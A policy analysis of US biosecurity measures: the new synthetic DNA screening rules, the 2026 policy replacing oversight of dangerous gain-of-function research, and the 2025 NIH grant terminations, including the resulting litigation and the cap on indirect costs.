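The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) requires people and institutions with federal life science funding, including those who receive it through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesis machines, only from certified "Adherent Suppliers." According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published a week after the policy, a supplier qualifies only if it screens every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software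 that NIST has verified, verifies its customers, reports flagged orders and keeps records for at least eight years.

The rules for benchtop DNA synthesizers changed the most. Under the 2024 framework, the government relied mainly on manufacturers to check buyers, and sequence screening was to come later. Under the new policy, a machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized. It may work offline only in limited cases, under conditions that NIST has verified. This would stop a legitimate owner's colleague from printing a toxin gene, which a check at the point of sale could not do.

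| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life science funding | The same, including subrecipients |
| Which suppliers qualify | Those that attest to compliance | Certified Adherent Suppliers |
| Screening software | Supplier's choice, using NIST standards where available | Must have NIST verification |
| Length screened | Windows of 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
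| Benchtop machines | Customer checks and tracking, with sequence screening from October 2026 | Machine refuses jobs that a verified screener has not authorized |
| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly |
| Records | At least 3 years | At least 8 years |
| Main enforcement | Condition of funding, resting on self-attestation | False Claims Act, loss of funding, up to 5 years' ineligibility |
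| Full effect planned | October 2026 | October 2027 |

The old framework was already due to adopt the same 50-nucleotide threshold in October 2026, so the main additions are the outside verification and the penalties.

The False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government, gives the policy unusual force. Under the act, the government can recover up to three times its losses, and private whistleblowers can sue on its behalf for a share of the money. A laboratory manager who saw a university falsely certify its purchases could therefore start a case without waiting for a federal inspector, which matters when agencies are short of staff. A researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control purchases centrally.

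The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language summary of the report in *Science*. It would therefore be fully in force around 11 October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* advises research institutions to work out how the rules affect their operations before the purchasing deadlines.

### Whether NIST can do the work

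NIST has to write the standards for screening orders and verifying customers, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It also has to set timelines and procedures for reports, and test suppliers and their software by trying to get dangerous orders past them (red-teaming). Most of this work is ongoing, because the list and the tests will need updating as biological design tools improve.

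NIST already had a project on screening, and its page, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, was current in August 2026, three months before the new policy. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes NIST's benchmarks for screening tools as maturing and recommends building on them.

The policy's weak point is funding. It makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding," and 王 reports that the government did not provide enough money for the work. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and that its funding was uncertain. It is unclear how many people NIST has for the task, because GAO's figures combine its staff losses with those of the rest of the Commerce Department.

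A screening team need not cost much. The Institute for Progress estimated that a technical employee at CAISI costs roughly $350,000 a year, so a team of ten would cost about $3.5 million a year. Ten is only an illustration, and red-teaming every supplier might take more people. But even $3.5 million is more than a third of what Congress gave CAISI for 2026, so NIST could hardly take the money from its AI testing without hurting that work.

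Temporary funding laws generally limit agencies to the previous year's activities, so NIST may also have trouble starting new work on a large scale before Congress passes a full-year budget. If Congress does so in March 2027, NIST will have about seven months before the rules take full effect.

A delay at NIST would hold up suppliers and grantees, because suppliers can't qualify without verified software and grantees can't buy from suppliers that don't qualify. If NIST had not verified enough screening software by October 2027, the White House would have to postpone the rules or leave laboratories with too few lawful sources of DNA, and it would presumably postpone the rules.

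### Whether the rewrite was worth the wait

The administration had a good case that the old policy was inadequate. Suppliers could attest to screening that they did badly, and the framework had no regular federal test to catch this. The White House notes in the preamble to the new policy that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards. Self-attestation does little about this, because a careless firm can sign the same form as a careful one. Endy called the change from voluntary practice to verified compliance real progress.

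This explains why OSTP rewrote the framework, but not why the old requirements lapsed in practice in the meantime. The administration could have told grantees to follow the 2024 rules until new ones were ready, which would have cost almost nothing. Attestation is weak, but it would have steered federal money away from suppliers unwilling even to claim that they screened.

The delay also postponed the new and better rules. If OSTP had met its deadline of 3 August 2025 and allowed the same 340 days, they would have taken full effect in July 2026. They are now due in October 2027, 15 months later. The old framework's stricter stage, which would have required screening by function and at 50 nucleotides, was due on 13 October 2026, so those protections will also reach grantees a year later than the Biden administration had planned.

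The harm from the gap is hard to measure and may have been modest. Many large suppliers screened throughout, and the framework had never covered privately funded buyers. The gap was most likely to affect people who bought from suppliers that did not screen, and nobody has published a count of them. Meanwhile, the risk was rising. In August 2026 *Science* published work from Stanford and the Arc Institute in which AI had designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times. The viruses infect only bacteria, but scientists still had to turn the designs into physical DNA, which is the step screening is meant to control.

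The new policy is better than the old one if NIST does its part, and the wait for it was mostly avoidable. If a lack of money delays NIST's work past October 2027, the administration will have replaced a weak rule with a strong one that it can't carry out.

### What the policy leaves out

The largest gap is privately funded research. The new policy should "encourage" screening of all orders, but nothing requires it for companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal research money. NTI expects that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers could choose to screen everyone, but it sees little reason for suppliers with only private customers to pay for screening. An attacker is unlikely to have federal research money, so the rule works mainly by changing how suppliers handle orders from all their customers.

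Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the policy but told *Science* that someone could still order many short fragments from several suppliers and join them. Verified screeners' reports to the FBI may help with this if officials can use them to compare orders across companies. The requirement would not cover fragments shorter than 50 nucleotides. Esvelt also expects biosafety officers at research institutions to have a heavy workload.

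Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed to the benchtop machines that laboratories already own. The policy applies to new machines and, for existing ones, only encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks. She also noted that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch, and that the policy does not apply outside the United States. About 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk.

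Hopkins is more hopeful about foreign suppliers, arguing that access to the American market could push them to adopt US requirements without a treaty. A large exporter might well do so, but a supplier that sells only in its own country would not have that incentive. She also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Certification might make it easier for attackers to find DNA suppliers that don't screen orders. In Monrad, Janika and Tessa's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), staff at the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio set goals for 2030. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent to catch sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want it to be hard for an attacker to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Grantees will need some way to find certified suppliers,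 but a public list would let an attacker focus on the suppliers missing from it, even though some of those would still screen. Requiring every supplier to screen would remove most of this problem.

Gronvall's broadest point was that screening is one tool among many, and that vaccines and hospital preparedness deserve more money too.

### Bills to cover every supplier

An executive policy can change with the next president, as the 2024 framework did, and it can't bind buyers who take no federal money. Congress could fix both problems, and companies that would have to comply are asking it to. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*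 (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter.

The AI companies have an interest in requiring checks on DNA orders because the burden falls on other businesses. The manufacturers have a commercial motive too, because a universal rule would impose the same costs on rivals that now skip screening. These motives don't make the proposal wrong, but they do justify Hopkins' warning about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Established firms might, for instance, favor tests that only a large company could afford to pass.

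Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the commerce secretary to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The requirement would apply to every supplier selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial testing, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The institute also describes a smaller bipartisan bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, which would have NIST develop technical standards.

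The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced later, on 31 August 2026, and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills have bipartisan support, but neither had become law by mid-November. Like the bills on AI testing, they will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

NTI has in effect given up on this session and wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. The merged bill would cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer that sells to customers in the United States or abroad, regardless of who funds the buyer. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test the screening tools, including on AI-designed sequences. Lawmakers would still have to appropriate money for that testing.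 Otherwise, NIST would have more work and the same uncertain budget.

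## Oversight of high-risk pathogen research

Screening DNA orders guards against outsiders, but some federally funded scientists already keep dangerous pathogens in their laboratories, and a few of their experiments could make those pathogens more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for such experiments and ordered a new oversight policy, which came out in July 2026. The suspension was a policy decision rather than a result of the cuts, but ending it depends on reviewers whom the government may struggle to find.

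### The 2024 policy

A study of how a flu virus escapes a vaccine might help vaccine makers or an attacker, so it counts as dual-use research. On 6 May 2024, OSTP issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, to take effect a year later. It merged three older policies and covered more pathogens.

The policy had two levels of oversight. Category 1 applied to a list of dangerous agents, including all select agents and the most hazardous human pathogens. An experiment on one of them needed review if scientists could reasonably expect any of nine outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to drugs, and others could misuse the results with little or no modification. Category 2 applied to experiments that would make a pathogen that could cause a pandemic more harmful, more contagious or better at evading immunity, or would bring back an extinct one.

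Scientists had to flag their own work for review. A committee at their institution then weighed the risks and benefits and drafted a safety plan. The funding agency decided whether to fund Category 1 projects. Category 2 projects also went to a panel at the agency's parent department, whose members did not report to the head of the office that might pay for the work. The government could fund these projects only if the panel found that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the question equally well.

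The policy's AI provisions were voluntary, and universities faced no penalty for ignoring them. The policy encouraged institutions to review computational research, regardless of who funded it, if it could produce models that directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new biological agent.

### What the executive order changed

Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Research institutions had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Two days after the order, NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research, according to its *Implementation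 Update* (2025). By 9 May no other agency had told institutions what to do.

The order defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes. These resemble the old Category 1 outcomes, but the order has no list of pathogens. Trump directed agencies to end funding for such research in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. Other federally funded dangerous gain-of-function projects were to stop at least until OSTP had revised or replaced the 2024 policy, which it had 120 days to do, until 2 September 2025.

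Trump also ordered agencies to write penalties into research awards, including False Claims Act liability and up to five years without federal life science grants. These penalties are now used to enforce the DNA screening policy.

### The projects NIH paused

On 18 June 2025 NIH (2025) announced that it would terminate dangerous gain-of-function projects in the foreign countries covered by the order and suspend the others. By mid-July it had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis and HIV research, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. The group also reports that Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, sent the White House a letter flagging another 172 awards for possible suspension. It gives no separate number for the foreign projects that NIH terminated.

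NIH and its critics describe the selection of studies differently. According to a *Washington Post* report cited by Treatment Action Group, Memoli overruled the agency's experts and added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had judged safe. In a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH blamed staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). It said they had been asked for projects that might fit the definition and had "inappropriately" shortened the list by deciding for themselves which ones did.

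In both accounts, specialists thought some projects were harmless and a senior official had them paused anyway. The order partly supports the specialists, because it suspends research that is dangerous, while NIH paused research that might be. Pausing the longer list for a few weeks while experts sorted it could be a reasonable precaution, but a pause of more than a year is harder to justify.

Tuberculosis made up so much of the list because NIH flagged 12 of the 22 awards under the clause on drug resistance. Scientists studying how the bacterium survives a drug may have to work with resistant strains or alter the genes involved. Treatment Action Group says most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find such genes, and that some were meant to weaken the bacterium. The 2024 policy had expressly excluded the tuberculosis bacterium from its Category 1 list.

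ASM (2025), the American Society for Microbiology, protested to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations. It wrote that NIH had stopped tuberculosis experiments that scientists had done safely for more than 40 years, and that agencies and their staff disagreed about how to interpret the order. Many of the signatories represent researchers or patients who stood to lose from the pause. Opponents of gain-of-function research weren't satisfied either. In September 2025, Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virology. NIH may have paused some safe research while continuing to fund some risky research.

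### The 2026 replacement

OSTP approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) on 20 July 2026 and released it on 28 July, almost 11 months late.

The new policy bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and for any life science research conducted in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad by an institution or person of concern. Potentially threatening research in other countries can go ahead if the funding agency is satisfied with the oversight there.

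Its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research is wider than the one in the order. It includes work with a "substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes, even if nobody intends it, and its clause on making hosts more susceptible covers animals and plants as well as people. It also covers creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. Some scientists fear that immune systems could not recognize these organisms.

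| | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens covered | A list of dangerous agents, plus any pathogen with pandemic potential | Any biological agent, judged by risk |
| Main question for reviewers | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Is this dangerous gain-of-function research? If so, no funding |
| Final review | Funding agency, or a department panel for pandemic pathogens | One independent board for the whole government |
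| Purely computational work | Voluntary review by institutions | Allowed, unless it involves an entity of concern |
| Penalties | Loss of current and future federal funding | Loss of funding, up to 5 years' ineligibility, False Claims Act liability |

A scientist must now state in writing whether a proposal is or might be dangerous gain-of-function research, and an official at the institution must certify the application. If the work might qualify, an institutional committee of at least five experts assesses the risks and plans how to change the experiment so that it does not produce a prohibited result. The new government-wide board then has about 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, to make a recommendation to the funding agency. Scientists whose work unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

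The policy treats AI mainly as a possible source of physical experiments. For example, a federally funded laboratory may use an AI model to design a flu virus that existing vaccines would not stop, but a proposal to make the virus would need review and would probably be refused. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. Instead, OSTP will gather an interagency group to monitor developments, with no deadline and no stated duty to report.

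The 2024 policy advised institutions to review the models themselves. That advice no longer applies, and because institutions didn't have to follow it, the practical loss may be small. But someone can take a dangerous design out of the laboratory as a file, and people without federal grants can try to make it. The remaining check on them is DNA screening, which is not yet mandatory for most private buyers.

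Privately funded experiments are also largely outside the ban. Institutions that receive federal life science money must report such work every year, while others are only encouraged to adopt similar oversight. A strategy on private research was due in early November 2025, but the July 2026 policy still lists it as something a working group will explore.

### Whether stricter rules were needed

The administration bases its case on laboratory accidents and weak enforcement. *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the order, says that laboratory incidents probably caused COVID-19 and the 1977 Russian flu. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because even a small chance of an accident is a serious risk if an experiment could start a pandemic.

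Independent reporting supports the complaint about enforcement. The Intercept (2021) found notes suggesting that NIH and EcoHealth Alliance, a group NIH funded, had worked together to avoid extra oversight of experiments with hybrid coronaviruses. EcoHealth had suggested the wording of the rule for stopping the work, which NIH said it had added out of caution. An outside board and random audits are sensible responses to that kind of problem.

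Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, welcomes the case-by-case review because no list can cover everything biologists might make. He also answers the objection that the country needs dangerous gain-of-function research to fight pandemics. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff had argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that knowing how genes make microbes more or less virulent is essential for detecting and treating disease. In *Headwinds and harm* (2026), Wain-Hobson replies that they confuse ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asks for one example of the dangerous kind leading to a test, drug or vaccine.

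The distinction is fair, but the new policy doesn't make it easy to apply. The government will not fund an experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but it may fund one with only the potential for that outcome, meaning a likelihood that experts consider more than trivial. The policy never defines "substantial," so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the government may fund the same tuberculosis study.

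The term "biological agent" is also very broad. It includes any microorganism that can harm a living thing, so read literally it covers viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors are interested in using these viruses to treat resistant infections, and a scientist might alter one to attack more strains. That would change its host range, which is one of the seven outcomes. The project would then be excluded only if it could not have "significant negative societal consequences", which is also a matter of judgment.

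ASPR calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), and adds that it does not prohibit the development of medical countermeasures. Some scientists who wanted tighter rules dispute that it is clear. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford, said the possible ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive," according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urges agencies to adopt objective criteria that both experts and AI systems could use in reviews.

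The strongest objection is that the definition is vague, which agencies can still address in their guidance. If they don't, the tuberculosis suspensions are a good reason to worry, because officials used a similar definition to stop work that their own specialists considered safe.

### Who will do the reviewing

Scientists and universities do much of the paperwork. Federal officials have the harder job of finding dangerous projects that applicants have missed or hidden, and they must check the statements on every life science proposal they consider for funding.

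At NIH, the relevant expertise is concentrated in NIAID. NIH has lost about a fifth of its staff, and NIAID employees expected their institute to give biodefense and pandemic preparedness a lower priority, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. The expected shift in priorities does not itself remove any reviewers, but it gives specialists in those fields less reason to stay.

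The new board will need members without conflicts of interest from more than a dozen fields, including microbiology, cybersecurity and law enforcement. In February 2026 the government's existing advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, had only five of its 25 voting seats filled and had not met since November 2024, according to an opinion article in Infection Control Today, *US Biodefense Policy Under Scrutiny* (2026).

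The board may also start with a backlog. If it had to examine the 40 or so awards suspended in 2025 and the 172 others that Memoli flagged, it would have more than 210 cases before any new proposal arrived. It can also audit up to 25 percent of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered, which would mean up to 2,500 audits if scientists submitted 10,000 statements in a year. But the audits are optional, so an understaffed board could skip them, and the policy would then rely on scientists' own word, as the old one did.

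The White House makes the final decision on every agency's plan for carrying out the policy, and its biosecurity team at times had no staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the White House had since relied on a small, changing group that included someone from RAND working part-time and a junior fellow without a security clearance.

NIH is rewriting its general laboratory safety rules at the same time. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them from genetic engineering to all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research. Some of the same university safety staff will probably have to implement both sets of rules.

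### A policy change that now needs staff

This report classifies the end of the 2024 policy and the suspension of research as policy decisions because Trump's order explicitly stopped both, and NIH would have had to pause the projects even with a full staff. Lost expertise may have delayed the replacement policy, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The new policy gives the government a stronger mandate, but oversight has not yet been restored. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept all the flagged projects paused until the agency had its own rules in place. The board was due by 18 October and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, although another passage in the policy allows until January for the guidance. NIH does not appear to have announced an end to the pause by late November, which would mean that some tuberculosis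 projects had been stopped for about 16 months.

Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and train their researchers. Until an institution has its procedures in place, it can't send a funding agency any proposal that needs the board's review.

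## NIH grant terminations and the research pipeline

NIH paused about 40 awards under the gain-of-function order, but in 2025 it canceled or froze several thousand others for different reasons. Congress kept the agency's total budget roughly level, so these losses came from officials stopping awards and from NIH paying slowly for the rest. The losses included a network that looked for new viruses abroad and nine centers that were developing antiviral drugs.

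### What a grant pays for

More than 80 percent of NIH's money goes to grants, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). A grant funds a particular project at a university or research institute, usually for several years with a payment each year. It covers direct costs, which are the project's own salaries, materials and equipment, and indirect costs, which include buildings, administration and compliance work such as that of biosafety staff.

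One of the nine antiviral centers, the AI-Driven Structure-Enabled Antiviral Platform, brought together the Sloan Kettering Institute, the Drugs for Neglected Diseases Initiative and the company PostEra, according to NIAID's *Antiviral Drug Discovery Centers for Pathogens of Pandemic Concern Award Recipients*. In projects of this kind, scientists work out the shape of a viral protein, and software suggests small molecules that might block it. Chemists make the best candidates, and a laboratory tests them on the virus, in high containment if the virus is dangerous enough. The results improve the software's next suggestions. A single award can therefore build biosecurity capacity by supporting a trained team, a secure laboratory, a set of pathogen data and an AI tool.

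The government directly employs few of the researchers that NIH grants support, but it would need them in an outbreak. If a grant is terminated, the data may survive, but the young scientists whose salaries it paid will look for other jobs.

### How many grants NIH ended

Grant terminations used to be rare at NIH. Published totals for 2025 differ by thousands because their compilers counted different things.

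The main independent count comes from Grant Witness, a volunteer project originally called Grant Watch, which combines federal databases with reports from researchers. By mid-June 2025 it had found 2,548 terminated grants, 80 of which NIH had reinstated, and more than $3.2 billion in lost funding, according to *The toll of NIH funding cuts* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025). The project counts the money left in a grant when NIH stopped paying, and it leaves out grants that seem to have been reinstated.

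By that method, Mairson (2025), who prepared the project's weekly reports, put lost funding at $2.39 billion on 19 September and $1.30 billion by 15 October. The figure most likely fell because many grants had been reinstated.

An official count by the Congressional Research Service (2025) found that 977 NIH grants, with $1.7 billion in obligations (money the government had formally committed), had been terminated by 28 November. It included only grants that HHS had terminated in accordance with a presidential memo. Oliveira (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, gives a larger count of 2,291 canceled projects and another 1,534 frozen ones.

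| Count | Date | Grants | Value | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker's Hospital Review, from Grant Watch | June 2025 | 2,548 terminated, 80 reinstated | $3.2 billion | Funding withdrawn, without reinstated grants |
| Mairson | 19 September 2025 | — | $2.39 billion | Money not paid out, without reinstated grants |
| Mairson | 15 October 2025 | — | $1.30 billion | Same |
| Congressional Research Service | 28 November 2025 | 977 | $1.7 billion | Obligations |
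| Oliveira | 2025 | 2,291 canceled, 1,534 frozen | — | — |

When NIH terminates a grant, the unspent money is a better measure of canceled research than the grant's full value, though analysts may report either. If NIH ends a $5 million award after the laboratory has spent $3.5 million, the unspent amount is $1.5 million. The gap between the two figures can be large. *Characterization of Research Grant Terminations* (2025), a study published in the medical journal *JAMA*, examined grants worth $1.81 billion and found that only $544 million, or 30 percent, was unspent.

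The same study found that NIAID had more grant money terminated than any other institute, about $506 million, although the mental health institute lost the largest number of grants. A few very large awards could explain the difference, and those for the antiviral centers were among NIAID's largest.

### The virus network and the antiviral centers

In 2020, NIH launched ten Centers for Research in Emerging Infectious Diseases (CREID) and projected spending $82 million on them over five years, or about $1.6 million a year for each center. Their scientists collected and studied mosquito-borne viruses and other pathogens that might jump from animals to people.

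One center, led by the University of California, Davis, sought to detect new viruses where people live close to forests in regions connected to the Congo and Amazon basins, according to GHTC's *NIH's termination of the CREID network ended EpiCenter* (2026). Another, led by the University of Washington, linked laboratories in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and South America to develop countermeasures, according to GHTC's *NIH's termination of the CREID network ended UWARN* (2026). The West African center had a pilot study of how hantavirus passes from rodents to humans, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Hantavirus outbreak research* (2026).

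On 6 June 2025 NIH ordered one center to stop work because officials had judged the network's research "unsafe for Americans and not a good use of taxpayer funding." All ten centers in the network closed. NIH did not explain the danger in its message, according to a *Science* report reposted in Paul's Newsline's *Trump administration continues its assault on science* (2025).

The safety concern is reasonable, because people who trap wild animals can catch diseases from them, and a laboratory can have an accident with the samples they bring back. But the risk at a center that collects viruses in forests differs from the risk at one that develops treatments, and NIH gave the same reason for closing the whole network. NIH could have reviewed each center, stopped the riskiest fieldwork and kept the rest.

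NIH probably saved little money, because the five-year awards were nearly over. It had planned to renew the network that year, so the main loss was the next five years of work, which a total of unspent money would not include. The centers could not help when Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks came in 2026, according to STAT's *NIH cuts weakened network primed to respond to outbreaks like Ebola*.

The antiviral centers were much bigger. NIH awarded about $577 million to establish all nine, an average of $64 million each (NIH, 2022). They were part of a five-year, $3.2 billion federal program to develop antiviral drugs against seven families of viruses that could cause pandemics (Cassetti, 2022, *Antiviral Drug Discovery (AViDD) Centers for Pathogens of Pandemic Concern*).

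NIH terminated the centers' awards in March 2025. Officials reasoned that the end of the COVID-19 pandemic "provides cause to terminate Covid-related grant funds," according to an internal document seen by Zimmer and Mandavilli (2025) of the *New York Times*. That reasoning applies to the centers' work on COVID-19 drugs but not to their work on other virus families, which the government had chosen because they might cause a future pandemic.

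The University of Minnesota led one of the centers, which included 16 other institutions. The center's leaders appealed and tried to work out which studies could continue. "Students and postdocs can't stop their studies just because a grant ended," Reuben Harris, one of the leaders, told the Star Tribune.

NIH's largest visible award for AI-driven antiviral work was also part of this program. PostEra, which uses machine learning to discover drugs, received $68 million, according to Shania Kennedy of the news site HealthITAnalytics. Yet NIH's overall funding for machine learning and AI rose by $468 million in 2025, one of the largest increases of any category, NPR found. NIAID has funded a new national center for computational modeling of the immune system, and NIH is contributing to the White House's Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific discovery, according to MeriTalk's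 *NIH Taps Maureen Falvella as Permanent CIO* (2026).

More AI funding does not necessarily improve biosecurity. A grant for software that reads cancer scans, for example, counts toward the AI total but does not help prepare for a new virus. AI models for antiviral drugs also need laboratory results to train on, which the antiviral centers were producing.

CREID has not returned. NIH does not appear to have announced that it was restoring the antiviral center program, though some of the centers' institutions may have recovered money through appeals or lawsuits. Both programs count as ended by policy because NIH stopped them with written decisions.

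### Which court can return the money

The American Public Health Association, the United Auto Workers union and 22 states sued over the terminations. On 16 June 2025 a federal judge in Massachusetts called them "void and illegal" and ordered NIH to restore some of the grants (Waldman, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration's Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*, 2025). The ruling covered roughly 800 grants (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, *High court OKs pause of $800 million in NIH grants*), which were worth about $783 million and included research on COVID-19 (University of Washington, *Supreme Court Rules on NIH Grant Cancellation*, 2025).

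On 21 August the Supreme Court suspended the order to reinstate the grants but left NIH's guidance struck down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Stays District Court Order Vacating NIH Grant Terminations* (2025). Chief Justice Roberts and the three liberal justices would have left the whole ruling in force, while Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh would have suspended all of it, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025). Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote, though no other justice agreed with her whole position, as Blank Rome's *Where Grant Litigation Stands After Supreme Court's Jurisdictional Ruling* explains. She thought a district court could review the policy behind the terminations but could not restore the grants themselves.

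Nobody can sue the federal government for money unless Congress has consented. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge unlawful agency decisions in district court. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the Supreme Court majority held that the Act's consent to lawsuits does not extend to orders enforcing an "obligation to pay money" under a grant. Those claims belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract disputes with the government.

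Grantees now have to split their claims between two courts, according to Feldesman's *U.S. Supreme Court Allows Hundreds of NIH Grant Terminations to Stand*. For example, a university with $1.5 million left in a terminated grant can ask a district judge to strike down the policy that NIH applied, which might protect other grants but will not restore its own. To recover the $1.5 million, it has to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The scientist who runs the project is in a weaker position because the university is normally the party to the grant.

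The order did not lead NIH to cancel all the restored grants again, and Grant Witness's estimate of lost funding fell by more than $1 billion in the following weeks. Grants that had not been restored by then are the harder cases.

The First Amendment is one of two other ways grantees might get their funding back. A case brought by University of California researchers concerns grants that agencies canceled because of viewpoints the grants expressed or were presumed to express. NIH and the National Science Foundation admitted searching for words such as "diversity," according to Higher Ed Dive's *Supreme Court declines Trump bid to revive DEI research funding cuts*. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal. These free speech claims can go to district court, according to The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court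 Declines To Review* (2026), although federal appeals courts differ on related questions. The case is unlikely to help virologists, because NIH closed their programs over the subject and supposed danger of the work, not over an opinion.

The other is a Massachusetts judgment that the administration can't terminate grants already awarded based solely on the president's current priorities. On 3 November the judge refused to suspend it (Manganis, 2026, *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*). This case is closer to CREID's, because CREID's stop-work order also cited "current agency priorities." But NIH had given safety as a reason too, so it could argue that priorities were not the sole basis. CREID's original five years have also run out, and a court can't easily order a renewal that NIH never granted.

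On 16 September 2026, 17 researchers filed another lawsuit, a class action against NIH, HHS and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk once led. They argue in the ACLU's *Complaint* (2026) that Congress designed NIH's grant procedures to protect science from partisan preconceptions.

### The 15 percent cap on indirect costs

In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay every institution the same indirect cost rate, 15 percent of direct costs. Each institution had previously negotiated its own rate with the government, typically 50 to 65 percent at major research universities, according to Klein (2026), who wrote for a company that sells grant software.

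The cap would have cost a university $450,000 on a grant with $1 million in direct costs and a 60 percent rate, assuming the rate applies to the whole $1 million.

| | 60 percent rate | 15 percent cap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Indirect costs | $600,000 | $150,000 | −$450,000 |
| Total | $1,600,000 | $1,150,000 | −$450,000 |

Under the cap, the scientist would still have the full $1 million for the experiments, but the university would lose three quarters of the grant's indirect costs, the money it uses to run the building. No fixed share of indirect costs goes to biosafety. If the university spends 5 percent of them on biosafety and other research compliance, this grant would provide $30,000 for that work before the cap and $7,500 after it. Across 100 such grants, the university would have $45 million less overall, including $2.25 million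 less for compliance.

A university could not skip safety rules, so it would have to take money from elsewhere or turn down research that is expensive to do safely. High-containment laboratories would be especially affected because they need special ventilation, constant maintenance and trained safety staff even when few experiments are under way. The cut would also have made it harder for universities to set up the review committees that the new policy on high-risk research requires.

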